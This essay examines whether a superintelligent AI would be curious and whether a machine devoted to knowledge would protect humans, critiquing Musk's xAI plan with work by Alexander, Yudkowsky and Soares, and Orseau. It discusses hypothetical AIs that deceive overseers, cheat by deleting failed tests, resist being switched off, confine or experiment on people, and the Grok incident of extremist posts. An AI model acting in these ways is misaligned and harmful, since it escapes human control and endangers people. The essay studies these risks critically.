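AlphaZero's games against itself show that two players can have identical representations and completely opposed goals. A single network judged every position for both players, so White and Black had the same knowledge and represented the board in the same way, but a position worth 0.8 to White was worth −0.8 to Black.

Language models show something similar with human values. To compare the models' politics with those of real politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play more than 30 politicians and party representatives and choose between policies. Its answers separated clearly into left and right. So one network, with the same knowledge, can produce many incompatible sets of preferences, depending on whom it is playing.

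Developers can also change a model's default preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training. The model presumably didn't need new beliefs about the world to get new preferences. The human-like preferences of today's models may be equally easy to change, and companies already aim to give their models distinct characters, as xAI does with Grok.

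A mind with no representation of pain could hardly care whether a person was in pain, and one that divided the world into completely unfamiliar categories might not be able to follow even a simple request. If capable minds tend to form categories we can recognise, it should be easier for us to tell them what we value and to check whether they have understood.

But a con artist can also be good at understanding what someone values. He may know better than his victim's family that she is lonely, proud of her garden and worried about money, and he uses all of it to rob her. For that knowledge to make him want what she wants, it would also have to motivate him. Kantians think that reason can sometimes motivate people in this way, but measurements of representations don't show it happening.

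## How human intuitions about minds are formed and where they mislead

Jaanus thinks a superintelligence would be curious mainly because he can't imagine one that isn't. Critics reply that he is drawing on a narrow sample. Every mind that anyone has known closely belongs to a human or another animal, and natural selection shaped them all. Someone who had only ever heard people from one valley might think those people had no accent. Similarly, if every familiar mind gets hungry, fears death and explores new things, we may mistake these for features of all minds when they are only features of evolved animals.

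Guesses about very advanced minds often resemble the people who make them. In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the science writer John Horgan collects ideas about what a mind that filled the universe would do. The physicist Freeman Dyson guessed that it would seek knowledge. The novelist Olaf Stapledon thought it would be an artist whose works were universes. Horgan, who has written a book about the limits of science, expects it to puzzle over its own origin.

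These are only a few cases, and the novelist Stanisław Lem is an exception, since the sentient planet in his *Solaris* is inscrutable. Dyson also argued that knowledge is infinite, so the search for it would never have to end. But a mind that could seek knowledge forever might not want to.

### Motives in moving shapes

People need very little prompting to see a mind. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs moved slightly between exposures. The first group of 34 students had to write down what happened.

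All but one of the students described the shapes as living things, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight. The one who didn't describe the shapes as living things kept almost entirely to geometry, but she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

Heider and Simmel told the 36 students in a second group to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 27 described the disc as timid, helpless or the like. One student called the disc curious, and one called the small triangle inquisitive. So the way a piece of cardboard moves can make it seem curious.

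The students' stories had some basis in the film. The film-makers had made one shape hit another until it stopped moving, so people understandably saw a fight. When a third group watched the film backwards, all but two of the 44 still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. Heider and Simmel also used words like "fight" and "chase" to describe the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Describing the shapes as people is false, but it summarises their movements very efficiently.

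### When people anthropomorphise

Psychologists call this habit anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something without enough evidence that it has them. *On seeing human* (2007), an influential paper by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes three causes to explain why people do this much more in some situations than in others.

People see nonhuman things as humanlike for three reasons. The first is that knowledge about humans comes to mind easily. We learn about ourselves early and in great detail, so we use that knowledge when we meet something unfamiliar. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports Epley's view that the human lens is the only one we have, and that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make us think of a person. The second reason is that we want to understand and predict whatever we are dealing with. The third is a lack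 of company, which is why lonely people are more inclined to see their pets and gadgets as humanlike.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested whether the wish to understand things leads people to see minds in them. They gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some people read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, with no mention of control. Everyone was then asked to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and was told to take the questions literally.

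The unpredictable gadgets scored 2.02 on average and the predictable ones 1.69. People also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't attributing minds to them out of fondness. The difference is fairly small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most people didn't seriously think the gadgets were conscious. But in the same series of experiments, people anthropomorphised more when they had an incentive to predict correctly, and thinking of something as humanlike made it seem easier to understand.

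If this account is right, we should expect people to model a superintelligence on themselves, because it would be unfamiliar, hard to predict and extremely important to predict. People who write about superintelligence are probably more curious than most, since an incurious person would have little reason to take up the subject. They would therefore be likely to expect curious machines whether or not advanced minds had to be curious. However, rating alarm clocks is very different from forming a considered view about superintelligence, and nobody has tested whether curious people expect machines to be more curious than other people do.

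### What people attribute to chatbots

People have more reason to think of a human with chatbots than with triangles, because chatbots answer in fluent sentences. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious, reason, make plans or feel emotions. According to TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT*, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to it. This figure includes people who attributed only a little, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT has experiences like their own.

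The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, reports that the people who used ChatGPT most were the most likely to attribute consciousness to it. Using ChatGPT may make it seem more conscious, or people who already suspect it's conscious may enjoy talking to it more. Colombatto says most experts deny that current AI could be conscious. If they are right, familiarity isn't correcting the public's mistake the way it tends to correct children's mistakes about animals.

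Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. In May 2026, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people who had used the models for social, emotional or personal purposes, and describe them as having formed bonds of connection and trust. If loneliness makes people see minds in gadgets, it may well make them see minds in chatbots that ask about their day, though people can enjoy a chatbot's company without thinking that it feels anything.

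Chatbots are also changing what people imagine when they think of a machine mind. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that when American adults were asked in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and only 8% named robots and science fiction. Basing expectations on real systems seems better than basing them on films. But these systems learned from human writing, so they may strengthen the impression that any intelligent thing will be rather like us.

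### The space of possible minds

Philosophers have made the same criticism without relying on psychology. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a space with many divisions, rather than a single line between minds and mindless things or a smooth scale from less mind to more. He thought researchers could map this space by studying what different systems can do and how they do it. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) explains that it contains the animal minds on Earth, any minds that exist elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind we might build.

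Bostrom pictures humans as a small, tight cluster in this space. If you saw the brains of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side, you might not be able to tell whose was whose, and under a microscope you would find the same types of neuron in the same layers. Their personalities may seem to us about as different as two people's can be because we have only compared people with other people.

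He borrows an example from Yudkowsky to show how this can mislead us. The covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive, and treated her attractiveness as a property that anyone would notice, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone fascinated by distant galaxies could make the same mistake by thinking of galaxies as fascinating in themselves, and so expecting any mind clever enough to understand a galaxy to be fascinated by it.

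Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could be much stranger than an alien, because it needn't care about things like food, injury or offspring. We could reasonably expect an alien to care about such things because it would have evolved.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players, as a real example of a system that succeeds without human feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is neither happy nor sad. Its programmers didn't give it pleasure or pain because predicting and choosing moves doesn't require them.

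Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that we feel pain because of how our brains evolved. Pain probably began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, perhaps without involving a brain. Animals later developed a general signal that meant "don't do that again", and humans came to feel bad just from thinking about an action that had hurt them. A mind with a different history could learn from its mistakes by simply changing its predictions about which actions work.

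The chess engine Stockfish is a good counterexample to the idea that expert play requires feelings. It's less useful as a model of a mind without curiosity, because its programmers gave it the rules of chess. It never has to find out what sort of world it is in, which is when curiosity would help most. Its success at one difficult task without curiosity therefore doesn't show that a machine could do everything without it.

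### Why counting possible minds doesn't help

The chance that a new mind would fall outside the small part of the space of possible minds that humans occupy depends on how likely each mind is to exist. We can't infer it from the size of that part alone.

We can't solve this by treating all possible minds as equally likely. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to 0 if each were zero, and to more than 1 if each were above zero, however small.

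The claim that most possible minds lack curiosity is hard to interpret, because the share of curious minds depends on the order in which you list the minds, and the idea of a possible mind doesn't determine that order. The same problem arises with whole numbers. In the usual order, half of them are even. But if you list one odd number, then two even ones, then the next odd number, and so on (1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12), every whole number still appears exactly once, yet about two-thirds of any long stretch from the start will be even.

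In practice, what matters is the order in which evolution and engineers are likely to reach different possible minds. Nobody builds an AI by picking a program at random. Existing language models learned from human writing, so they start out close to human minds in at least some respects. The critique is therefore weaker for these models than for minds in general.

Bostrom suggests inheritance as one way to predict a machine's motives. If engineers made a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, it might keep that person's motives even after they made it far more intelligent. He warns that the copying, or later improvements, could easily corrupt those motives. A language model copies what people wrote rather than how their brains work, so there is even more reason to be cautious about what it inherits.

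Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument than the size of the space of possible minds, because it considers how engineers make machines. They say that an enormous number of different kinds of mind could perform well in training, and that developers who rush are extremely unlikely to get one that shares human values. But the kinds that perform well aren't necessarily equally likely. To know the odds, we would have to know which kinds training is most likely to produce.

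### Minsky's argument from shared constraints

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked whether humans could talk to intelligent aliens. He thought we could if they were willing to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He argued that any search for ideas would find some much sooner than others. Every problem-solver also has limited space, time and materials, and he expected these limits to push different minds towards the same useful ideas.

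His main evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They listed the simplest possible Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that follow a short set of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

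Minsky concluded that any mind that begins with simple ideas will come across arithmetic long before it finds a different system that would do the same job. He called this the sparseness principle. It depends on simple programs being rare. There are only about 2 million programs of up to 20 bits, but about 10³⁰ patterns of 100 bits. So fewer than one pattern in 10²³ can come from such a short program, and a pattern that does is unlikely to have a similar pattern that also does.

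You can see how rigid arithmetic is by trying to remove the number 4. You would have to say that 2 + 2 is 5, and 5 would then have to be even. To keep arithmetic consistent, you would have to change the other numbers too, and you would end up with ordinary arithmetic under different names. If instead you make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 becomes 0 and 4 + 5 becomes 3. This system has some uses in mathematics, but it would be a poor way to count objects.

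Minsky expected aliens to have ideas of objects, causes and goals as well. If a scene has 50 features, they can form about a quadrillion combinations. A mind that treated each combination as something new would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. Grouping features into objects solves this problem, and he couldn't think of an equally simple alternative.

He listed seven things that he thought an intelligent alien would need:

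- subgoals
- descriptions made of parts
- symbols for causes
- memories
- ways to share out scarce resources
- planning
- enough self-awareness to look after itself

Curiosity isn't on the list. The nearest item is probably symbols for causes, because Minsky thought our minds look for a cause whenever anything changes, which helps us predict and control events. That is a tendency towards curious behaviour, and it might also explain why Heider and Simmel's students saw motives. Minsky thought we represent causes in the same way as objects, so when the disc suddenly moves, we look for something that made it move, and fear is an easy explanation.

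His argument gives some reason to expect representations to converge, particularly for simple ideas that almost any mind would find useful. He admitted the argument was very weak. He also said it might apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, while a species is still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. We might not be able to sympathise with what more advanced beings cared about, he said. He also thought sparseness must fail at some point, since complicated things can vary in many ways.

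Whether Minsky's reasoning extends to a curiosity drive depends on what the drive consists of. A reward for doing something you haven't done recently is very simple, and a search that tries simple rewards first might find it often. Human curiosity is much more complicated, since it includes wonder, boredom and an interest in gossip, and people tend to approve of it. So by Minsky's reasoning, advanced minds could share a simple taste for novelty without sharing the curiosity Jaanus has in mind. Minsky also had to assume that these minds would want to cooperate, and even curiosity just like ours wouldn't make them want to.

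### Anthropodenial and the cold machine

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists who feared anthropomorphism often made the opposite mistake. In the late 1990s he named it anthropodenial, the refusal to see humanlike traits that other animals do have. If you tickle a young chimpanzee, it makes panting sounds and comes back for more. De Waal thought it more sensible to call this laughter than to invent a technical term. Humans and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor, so when they behave alike in similar situations, the simplest explanation is usually that similar things are going on in their minds.

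This reply defends the animal evidence well. If a macaque gives up water to learn something it can't use, we shouldn't refuse to call it curious just because it's a monkey. But de Waal's reason for accepting such comparisons depends on common descent. In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), he warned that comparisons with humans become riskier for more distant species, such as ants, whose "queens" don't rule the colony. Machines share no ancestor with us, so his reason doesn't justify calling a chatbot curious when it says it is fascinated.

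People can also be too quick to deny that a machine has any motives. Films often show machines as cold and logical, and people tend to think of robots the same way. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported that people thought a robot had some ability to plan and remember, but almost no ability to feel hunger, fear or pain. Respondents had no special knowledge of what the robot was like inside, so this too was an intuition.

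Yudkowsky and Soares reject this picture, although their critics may associate them with it. They don't expect an AI to behave like a Vulcan, one of the coldly logical aliens in *Star Trek*, who loses a game because the opponent's winning strategy seems illogical. They imagine a machine that wants 200 different things, none of them human. One might be an odd sense of symmetry, and another a liking for code that uses memory elegantly, left over from when it helped the machine do something else. The machine might even have a distant equivalent of a sense of humour that no human would find funny. Such a machine could also have a curiosity drive.

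Critics of Jaanus sometimes rely on imagination too. Bostrom writes that we can easily conceive of a machine that only wants to count grains of sand, while Jaanus can't conceive of a superintelligence without curiosity. If human imagination is a poor guide to strange minds, neither is strong evidence. Bostrom has a somewhat stronger case because he needs only one possible example, whereas Jaanus is making a claim about every advanced mind. But describing a sand-counter in a sentence doesn't prove that anyone could build a superintelligent one.

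The critique of intuition removes a reason to believe that advanced machines must be curious, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe that they won't be. Similarly, if you learn that a clock stopped last week, you can't trust it when it reads noon, but it might still be noon. The critique doesn't affect arguments about the value of information, or experiments on which rewards help a learner, because we can check them without imagining what it would be like to be the machine.

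## Whether a machine devoted to knowledge would value people

The fifth step of the argument is that a machine that valued knowledge for its own sake, and above everything else, would value humans too. Elon Musk, the best-known defender of this claim, has made it the basis of his plan for safe AI.

### Musk's argument

Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's explanation of xAI's alignment plan from when the company was new. Musk wanted an AI that was "maximally curious" and tried to understand the universe. He thought it would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming a morality into the machine, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a machine trained to be good might become the exact opposite.

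Musk explained his reasoning more fully in the February 2026 interview *Elon Musk*, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how xAI's mission to understand the universe would protect people. Musk said that to understand the universe you have to be curious and you have to exist, so a machine with that mission should want intelligence to last and spread. It should want many kinds of intelligence, including human intelligence, as well as a large amount of it, which he calls "scope and scale". He thinks a curious machine would also want to see where humanity goes.

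He added that by getting rid of people, the machine would gain only enough material for a tiny increase in robots or solar cells, but would lose all the information associated with humanity, including how humans might develop in future. But Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes a video in which he says it is his intuition that a maximally curious AI would be safe.

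The claim that you must exist in order to understand is an ordinary instrumental convergence argument. It gives the machine a reason to preserve itself, and perhaps to build more minds that can help it, but not to preserve us unless we are also useful or interesting. Most of Patel's questions were about whether we would be interesting enough.

### Patel's objections

Patel pointed out that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it to. He hoped for a future like the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which immensely powerful machines live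 alongside people and look after them.

Chimpanzees are a less comforting example than Musk suggests. Researchers' curiosity about them helped win support for protecting them in the wild, but it also led scientists to infect chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV in laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health decided to stop supporting such research only in 2015, after years of ethical objections. Wild chimpanzees are still endangered, partly because people want their forests for farms and timber. So a more intelligent species that found chimpanzees interesting has protected some, experimented on others and taken the land of many more. A machine that valued only knowledge would lack the concern for the animals themselves that often motivated people to fight for the reserves and against the experiments.

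Patel then asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that we are more interesting than rocks. But a machine that found us more interesting than rocks might still prefer something else. As Patel said, we might be less interesting than whatever the machine could turn us into.

Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would be dull. Patel replied that the machine could make a million varieties of robot and give them their own star systems, while humans stayed on Earth. Zvi (2026) makes the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk thinks it would be foolish to expect to control something vastly more intelligent than we are, so what happens to us would depend mostly on the machine's interest in us.

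Patel also questioned whether a love of truth makes anyone kind. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, and he wouldn't have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk replied that a scientist who can't escape a system will do physics within it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944 but released him after about two weeks. He went on developing the V-2 missile, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died building it.

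Von Braun seems to have truly wanted to explore space, yet he worked for a cruel government, so his case supports Patel more than Musk. Musk's reply may explain why a scientist would work for such a government, but Patel had asked why a machine that was good at physics would care about people.

### What Musk said later in 2026

On 20 October 2026, the biographer Walter Isaacson released an interview with Musk on his podcast *The Builders*. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, Musk still named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for safe AI, and said a curious system would see human civilisation as a valuable example of evolution. But when Isaacson asked whether a superintelligence would rule people, Musk said it might not care to, and compared us to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whose daily affairs we leave alone. Kiến Thức's *Elon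 Musk nói 50% khả năng thế giới là mô phỏng* reports that he said a superintelligence might not care about our interests either. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* quotes him joking, "I hope AI is nice to us."

A superintelligence like that would resemble a birdwatcher who knows every nest in a wood but doesn't mind which chicks starve.

Musk also told Isaacson that we might be living in a simulation. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes his view that, if so, "any simulations that are boring will be truncated", so the most important thing is not to be boring. He had told Patel much the same, adding that people also stop their own simulations when they get dull. It is strange to combine this belief with the hope that a machine's interest will keep us safe, because if Musk is right about what interested observers do, we would be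 safe only while the machine found us interesting.

On 1 December, *Tablet* magazine released another interview with Musk, by the journalist Liel Leibovitz, as the first episode of *God Coded*. Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) reports that, when discussing why we haven't met any aliens, Musk allowed that humans may be too primitive to interest more advanced forms of life. He was talking about aliens, but a superintelligence could also find us too primitive to bother with.

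He gave Leibovitz a different reason for keeping humans. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he suggested that digital minds might prove fragile and that humans, who cope well with conditions on Earth, could serve as a safeguard. That could be a good reason for a machine with almost any goal to keep some people alive, but only until it had built a sturdier backup.

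Musk also now wants to give AI specific values. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as saying that we should try to "imbue AI with those values", meaning American ideals such as freedom of action and thought. He acknowledged that these values aren't held worldwide, but said he liked them. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of the *Tablet* interview with the same main title as the earlier one, adds that he spoke well of a proposal that AI maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole.

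A machine with that goal would have a direct reason to protect people, whether or not it found them interesting. But in 2023 Musk recommended curiosity partly because it avoided choosing whose values to use. He now seems willing to make that choice, which suggests that he no longer expects curiosity to be enough. He also does not appear to think the danger has passed, since Népszava's *Elon Musk* notes that he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

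### Fruit flies and control groups

Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a machine might find humans interesting. He replies that this interest would not necessarily protect people, since many scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm them.

The machine might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Control groups are a normal part of research, and a machine that loved knowledge would have reason to want them. Suppose that villages with deep wells are healthier than villages without them. The wells might make people healthy, or perhaps only healthy people have the energy to dig them. If both explanations predict the same figures, another year of watching will yield 0 bits about which is right. But if the machine picked half the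 villages at random and filled in their wells, it could settle the question and gain up to 1 bit. A human researcher would refuse to do this because it would hurt people, but the machine would need some value besides knowledge to refuse for that reason.

Alexander also expects the machine to lose interest eventually. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Even a machine fascinated by flourishing humans might want to study something else after a thousand years, and he suggests it might then prefer to replace us with sentient lizard-people.

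A machine devoted to knowledge might not need living humans at all. Alexander thinks it could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. The simulated people might be as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, if that took fewer resources and was good enough. The machine might also disagree with us about which parts of us are interesting. If the way fingerprints form turned out to be our most complex feature, and our food turned out to be a simple result of a few taste receptors, the machine might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed us sludge.

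Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that even if humans interested a superintelligence, it could find far more interesting uses for our matter and energy. For example, it could build other minds to study or talk to. They think that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds wouldn't be human. If the most interesting possible thing did resemble a human, they expect the result would be horrible.

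They also don't think it would help if the machine valued us as part of its history, because it could preserve our brains in amber or record the positions of our atoms in a file instead of keeping us alive. In the most plausible story they can think of in which humans go on living, the AI keeps such records, meets aliens in deep space and sells them a copy. The aliens then run digital humans in a sort of zoo, and it would be debatable whether everyone had died.

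All this is speculation about a kind of mind nobody has observed, and some of Alexander's examples are jokes. But Musk's position is harder to defend than his critics', because it fails if the machine has even one use for the same resources that is better, by its own standards, than a future of free and healthy people.

### How far scope and scale can protect people

The strength of Musk's bad-bargain argument depends on how much the machine could learn with the resources we use. Less than half a billionth of the sun's light falls on Earth, so a machine that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving us that light.

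Suppose, for illustration, that the machine could learn 10²¹ bits in a century using all the sunlight except ours. If its learning were proportional to its energy use, our sunlight would let it learn about 450 billion more bits. People would have to teach it more than that to be worth the light they use. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that happy, healthy, free humans aren't an especially efficient way to produce truths.

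But research may have sharply diminishing returns. If the machine learned another 10¹² bits each time its energy doubled, it would learn only about 650 bits by adding our sunlight, roughly a line of text. It would surely learn more than that from a century of watching humanity, at least at first. So if discoveries get much harder to make as a machine uses more energy, Musk is right that it would be foolish to destroy us for a few more solar cells.

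However, the machine could do something other than destroy us or leave us alone. Musk says that one more copy of the same robot adds little of interest, and the same is true of people once you have studied enough of them. A pollster can estimate a country's opinion to within about 3 percentage points by asking 1,000 people, whether it has a million inhabitants or a hundred million. A machine that cared about scope might therefore keep a few thousand people from each culture and use the rest of the planet for something else. People might also disrupt its research, for example by trying to switch it off or building a rival, and a small, enclosed population would be much less able to do so.

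Diversity therefore gives the machine a reason to keep some humans, but not necessarily to keep many or to leave them free.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau, gives an exact definition of what a machine devoted to knowledge would maximise. The agent starts with weighted hypotheses about how the world will respond to its actions. In the original version, every hypothesis is deterministic, so it predicts exactly what the agent will see, and one wrong prediction rules it out. The agent acts to rule out as much of the total weight as it can.

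One way to score such an agent is −log₂ ρ(h), where h is everything it has done and seen, and ρ(h) is the probability its original beliefs gave to what it saw, given what it did. If it begins with eight equally likely hypotheses and an experiment leaves two, ρ(h) is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits.

The score stops working when the world contains real chance. Each toss of a fair coin halves ρ(h), which adds 1 bit to the score without ruling anything out, so an agent with this score would have the noisy-TV problem. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent maximises its expected information gain,

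V = E[ Σᵢ wᵢ(h) log₂ (wᵢ(h) / wᵢ) ]

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i at the start, wᵢ(h) is its weight after the agent has seen h, and E is an average over what the agent expects to see if it follows its plan. A fair coin leaves all the weights where they were, so it adds nothing.

This answers one of Alexander's worries, that a machine whose curiosity depended on complexity might want to replace humans with random noise. But the formula contains only weights and the way observations change them, so it gives humans no special value. If observing a patch of mould had the same probabilities of producing the same changes in the weights as observing the city of Lisbon, the agent would value both equally. It would study people first only if they were the most informative thing within reach.

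The formula also limits how long any subject can stay interesting. An agent that begins with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about humans has 10 bits of uncertainty, so it can expect to gain at most 10 bits about which one is true, however long it watches. An agent with infinitely many hypotheses may always have something left to learn, though not necessarily about humans.

Ignoring noise would also make the agent ignore much of what people find interesting about each other. Suppose it has learned that each baker in a town has a 3% chance of quitting the trade in any year, and that nothing it could observe would improve this estimate. Seeing which baker quits this year would then teach it no more than seeing a coin toss. Musk thinks a curious machine would want to see how humanity develops, but to this agent any part of that development due to chance would be noise.

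The agent in the 2013 paper also avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape, because it would learn less there. By similar reasoning, it should hesitate to destroy a civilisation that it still had a lot to learn from, which supports Musk's argument. But the agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, so once it could predict what humanity would do if left alone, it wouldn't need to leave humanity alone to find out.

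The formula also helps with an ambiguity in the phrase "understand the universe". Zvi objects that the easiest way to answer the question of where humanity will go is to make the answer "nowhere". Alexander similarly imagines a machine that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and removes them all so that it can't be wrong about any. These objections apply to a machine that wants to be certain about what exists, but not to one that wants information gain, because destroying things it hasn't studied wouldn't give it the information they contained.

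| What the machine wants | What it does with random noise | What it does with an unread library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | Watches it forever | Reads it while it is still surprising |
| Certainty about what exists | Gets rid of it | Reads it or burns it, whichever is easier |
| Information gain | Ignores it | Reads it if nothing else would teach it more |

If people are a source of knowledge, the third machine is the best of the machines for them to live with. But it would have no reason to preserve people once it had learned what they could teach it, and it might prefer to use the resources that sustain them for something else.

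### The delusion box

Musk often says that AI must seek the truth, and that a deluded machine would only think it understood the universe. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), by Mark Ring and Orseau, gives him some support. They imagined a delusion box, a device that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent change what it sees, and asked what four kinds of ideal agent would do with it.

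A reward-seeking agent would set the box to always show it the highest possible reward. A goal-seeking agent would set it to show success. An agent that seeks correct predictions would set it to show something completely predictable, such as a blank screen forever. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would keep looking at the real world, because it can't learn much from a box that shows only what the agent set it to show.

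Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose own code was part of the world and could be damaged. An agent that was already giving itself the highest reward would only have to keep its code intact, so they concluded that it would behave just like an agent whose sole task was to survive. Although these arguments are about ideal agents that no real computer could run, they suggest that a love of knowledge has an unusual advantage as a goal, since a machine can't satisfy it by fooling itself.

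An agent that won't deceive itself may still deceive other people. Patel asked Musk whether a machine could lie to us while being right about the laws of physics. Musk answered that it would at least have to know what was physically real, and that physics was the one thing it couldn't fool. Patel agreed, but said it could fool us about what it had done. Deception can even help research. Doctors testing a drug give some patients a dummy pill and don't say who got it, because patients who knew might report different symptoms. Those patients have usually agreed to take part, but a machine that valued only knowledge would ask for consent only if asking improved the results.

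### Whether anyone could instil the goal

Everything so far assumes that engineers could give a machine a love of knowledge. Musk described several methods to Patel. He said engineers should train the machine to start from true, consistent premises and draw conclusions that follow from them. They should also test its inventions against reality, since a rocket with a design mistake will blow up, and build "debuggers" that can trace a mistaken or deceptive thought back to the part of training it came from.

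The first two methods teach the machine to be accurate, which is useful for almost any goal, including harmful ones. Patel added that a machine that learns by solving problems may find ways to cheat, such as deleting a test its code has failed, and people might not notice once its work was too advanced for them to check. The debuggers seem more promising, because engineers who could read a machine's thoughts might see what it wanted as well as whether it was right.

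Alexander explains why rewarding curious behaviour might not be enough. Suppose engineers reward a machine whenever it does something that looks curious. It uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity they can think of. It might want knowledge in the way they hoped, or it might be curious only about things that already exist. In that case it would have no interest in what future children might do, and might stop people from having children, since they would only make the world more complicated. Both goals would have led it to Guatemala, so it can't have learned from the rewards which one the engineers meant.

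Alexander admits that this is a problem for any goal, but he gives some reasons why curiosity is an especially hard one to aim for:

- Companies can practise on obedient systems now, because customers want them to do office work, and it isn't clear how a maximally curious AI would help with that.
- Researchers hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to help make its successors safe, but a curious one might prefer to study insects.
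- The goals that are nearly the right sort of curiosity may be unusually bad ones to get by accident, since they include a curiosity about what is inside us.
- If an obedient machine starts dissecting people, its owner can tell it to stop.

That last point is why Alexander thinks Musk should first build an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious, and change his mind if this went badly. Obedience is also dangerous, because it gives a great deal of power to whoever gives the orders, and Alexander appreciates that Musk is trying to avoid becoming a dictator. But he thinks Musk is still choosing the machine's goal by making it curious, and couldn't reverse that choice later.

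### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had promoted Grok as a truth-seeking AI, so some critics took the posts as evidence against his plan.

xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the software around Grok, which it said was separate from the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, the update had given Grok some old instructions. They told it to say things as they are without fear of offending people who were politically correct, to match the tone of the posts it was replying to, and to keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, this made Grok repeat the extremist views of some users when it should have refused. The company said that it had removed the instructions.

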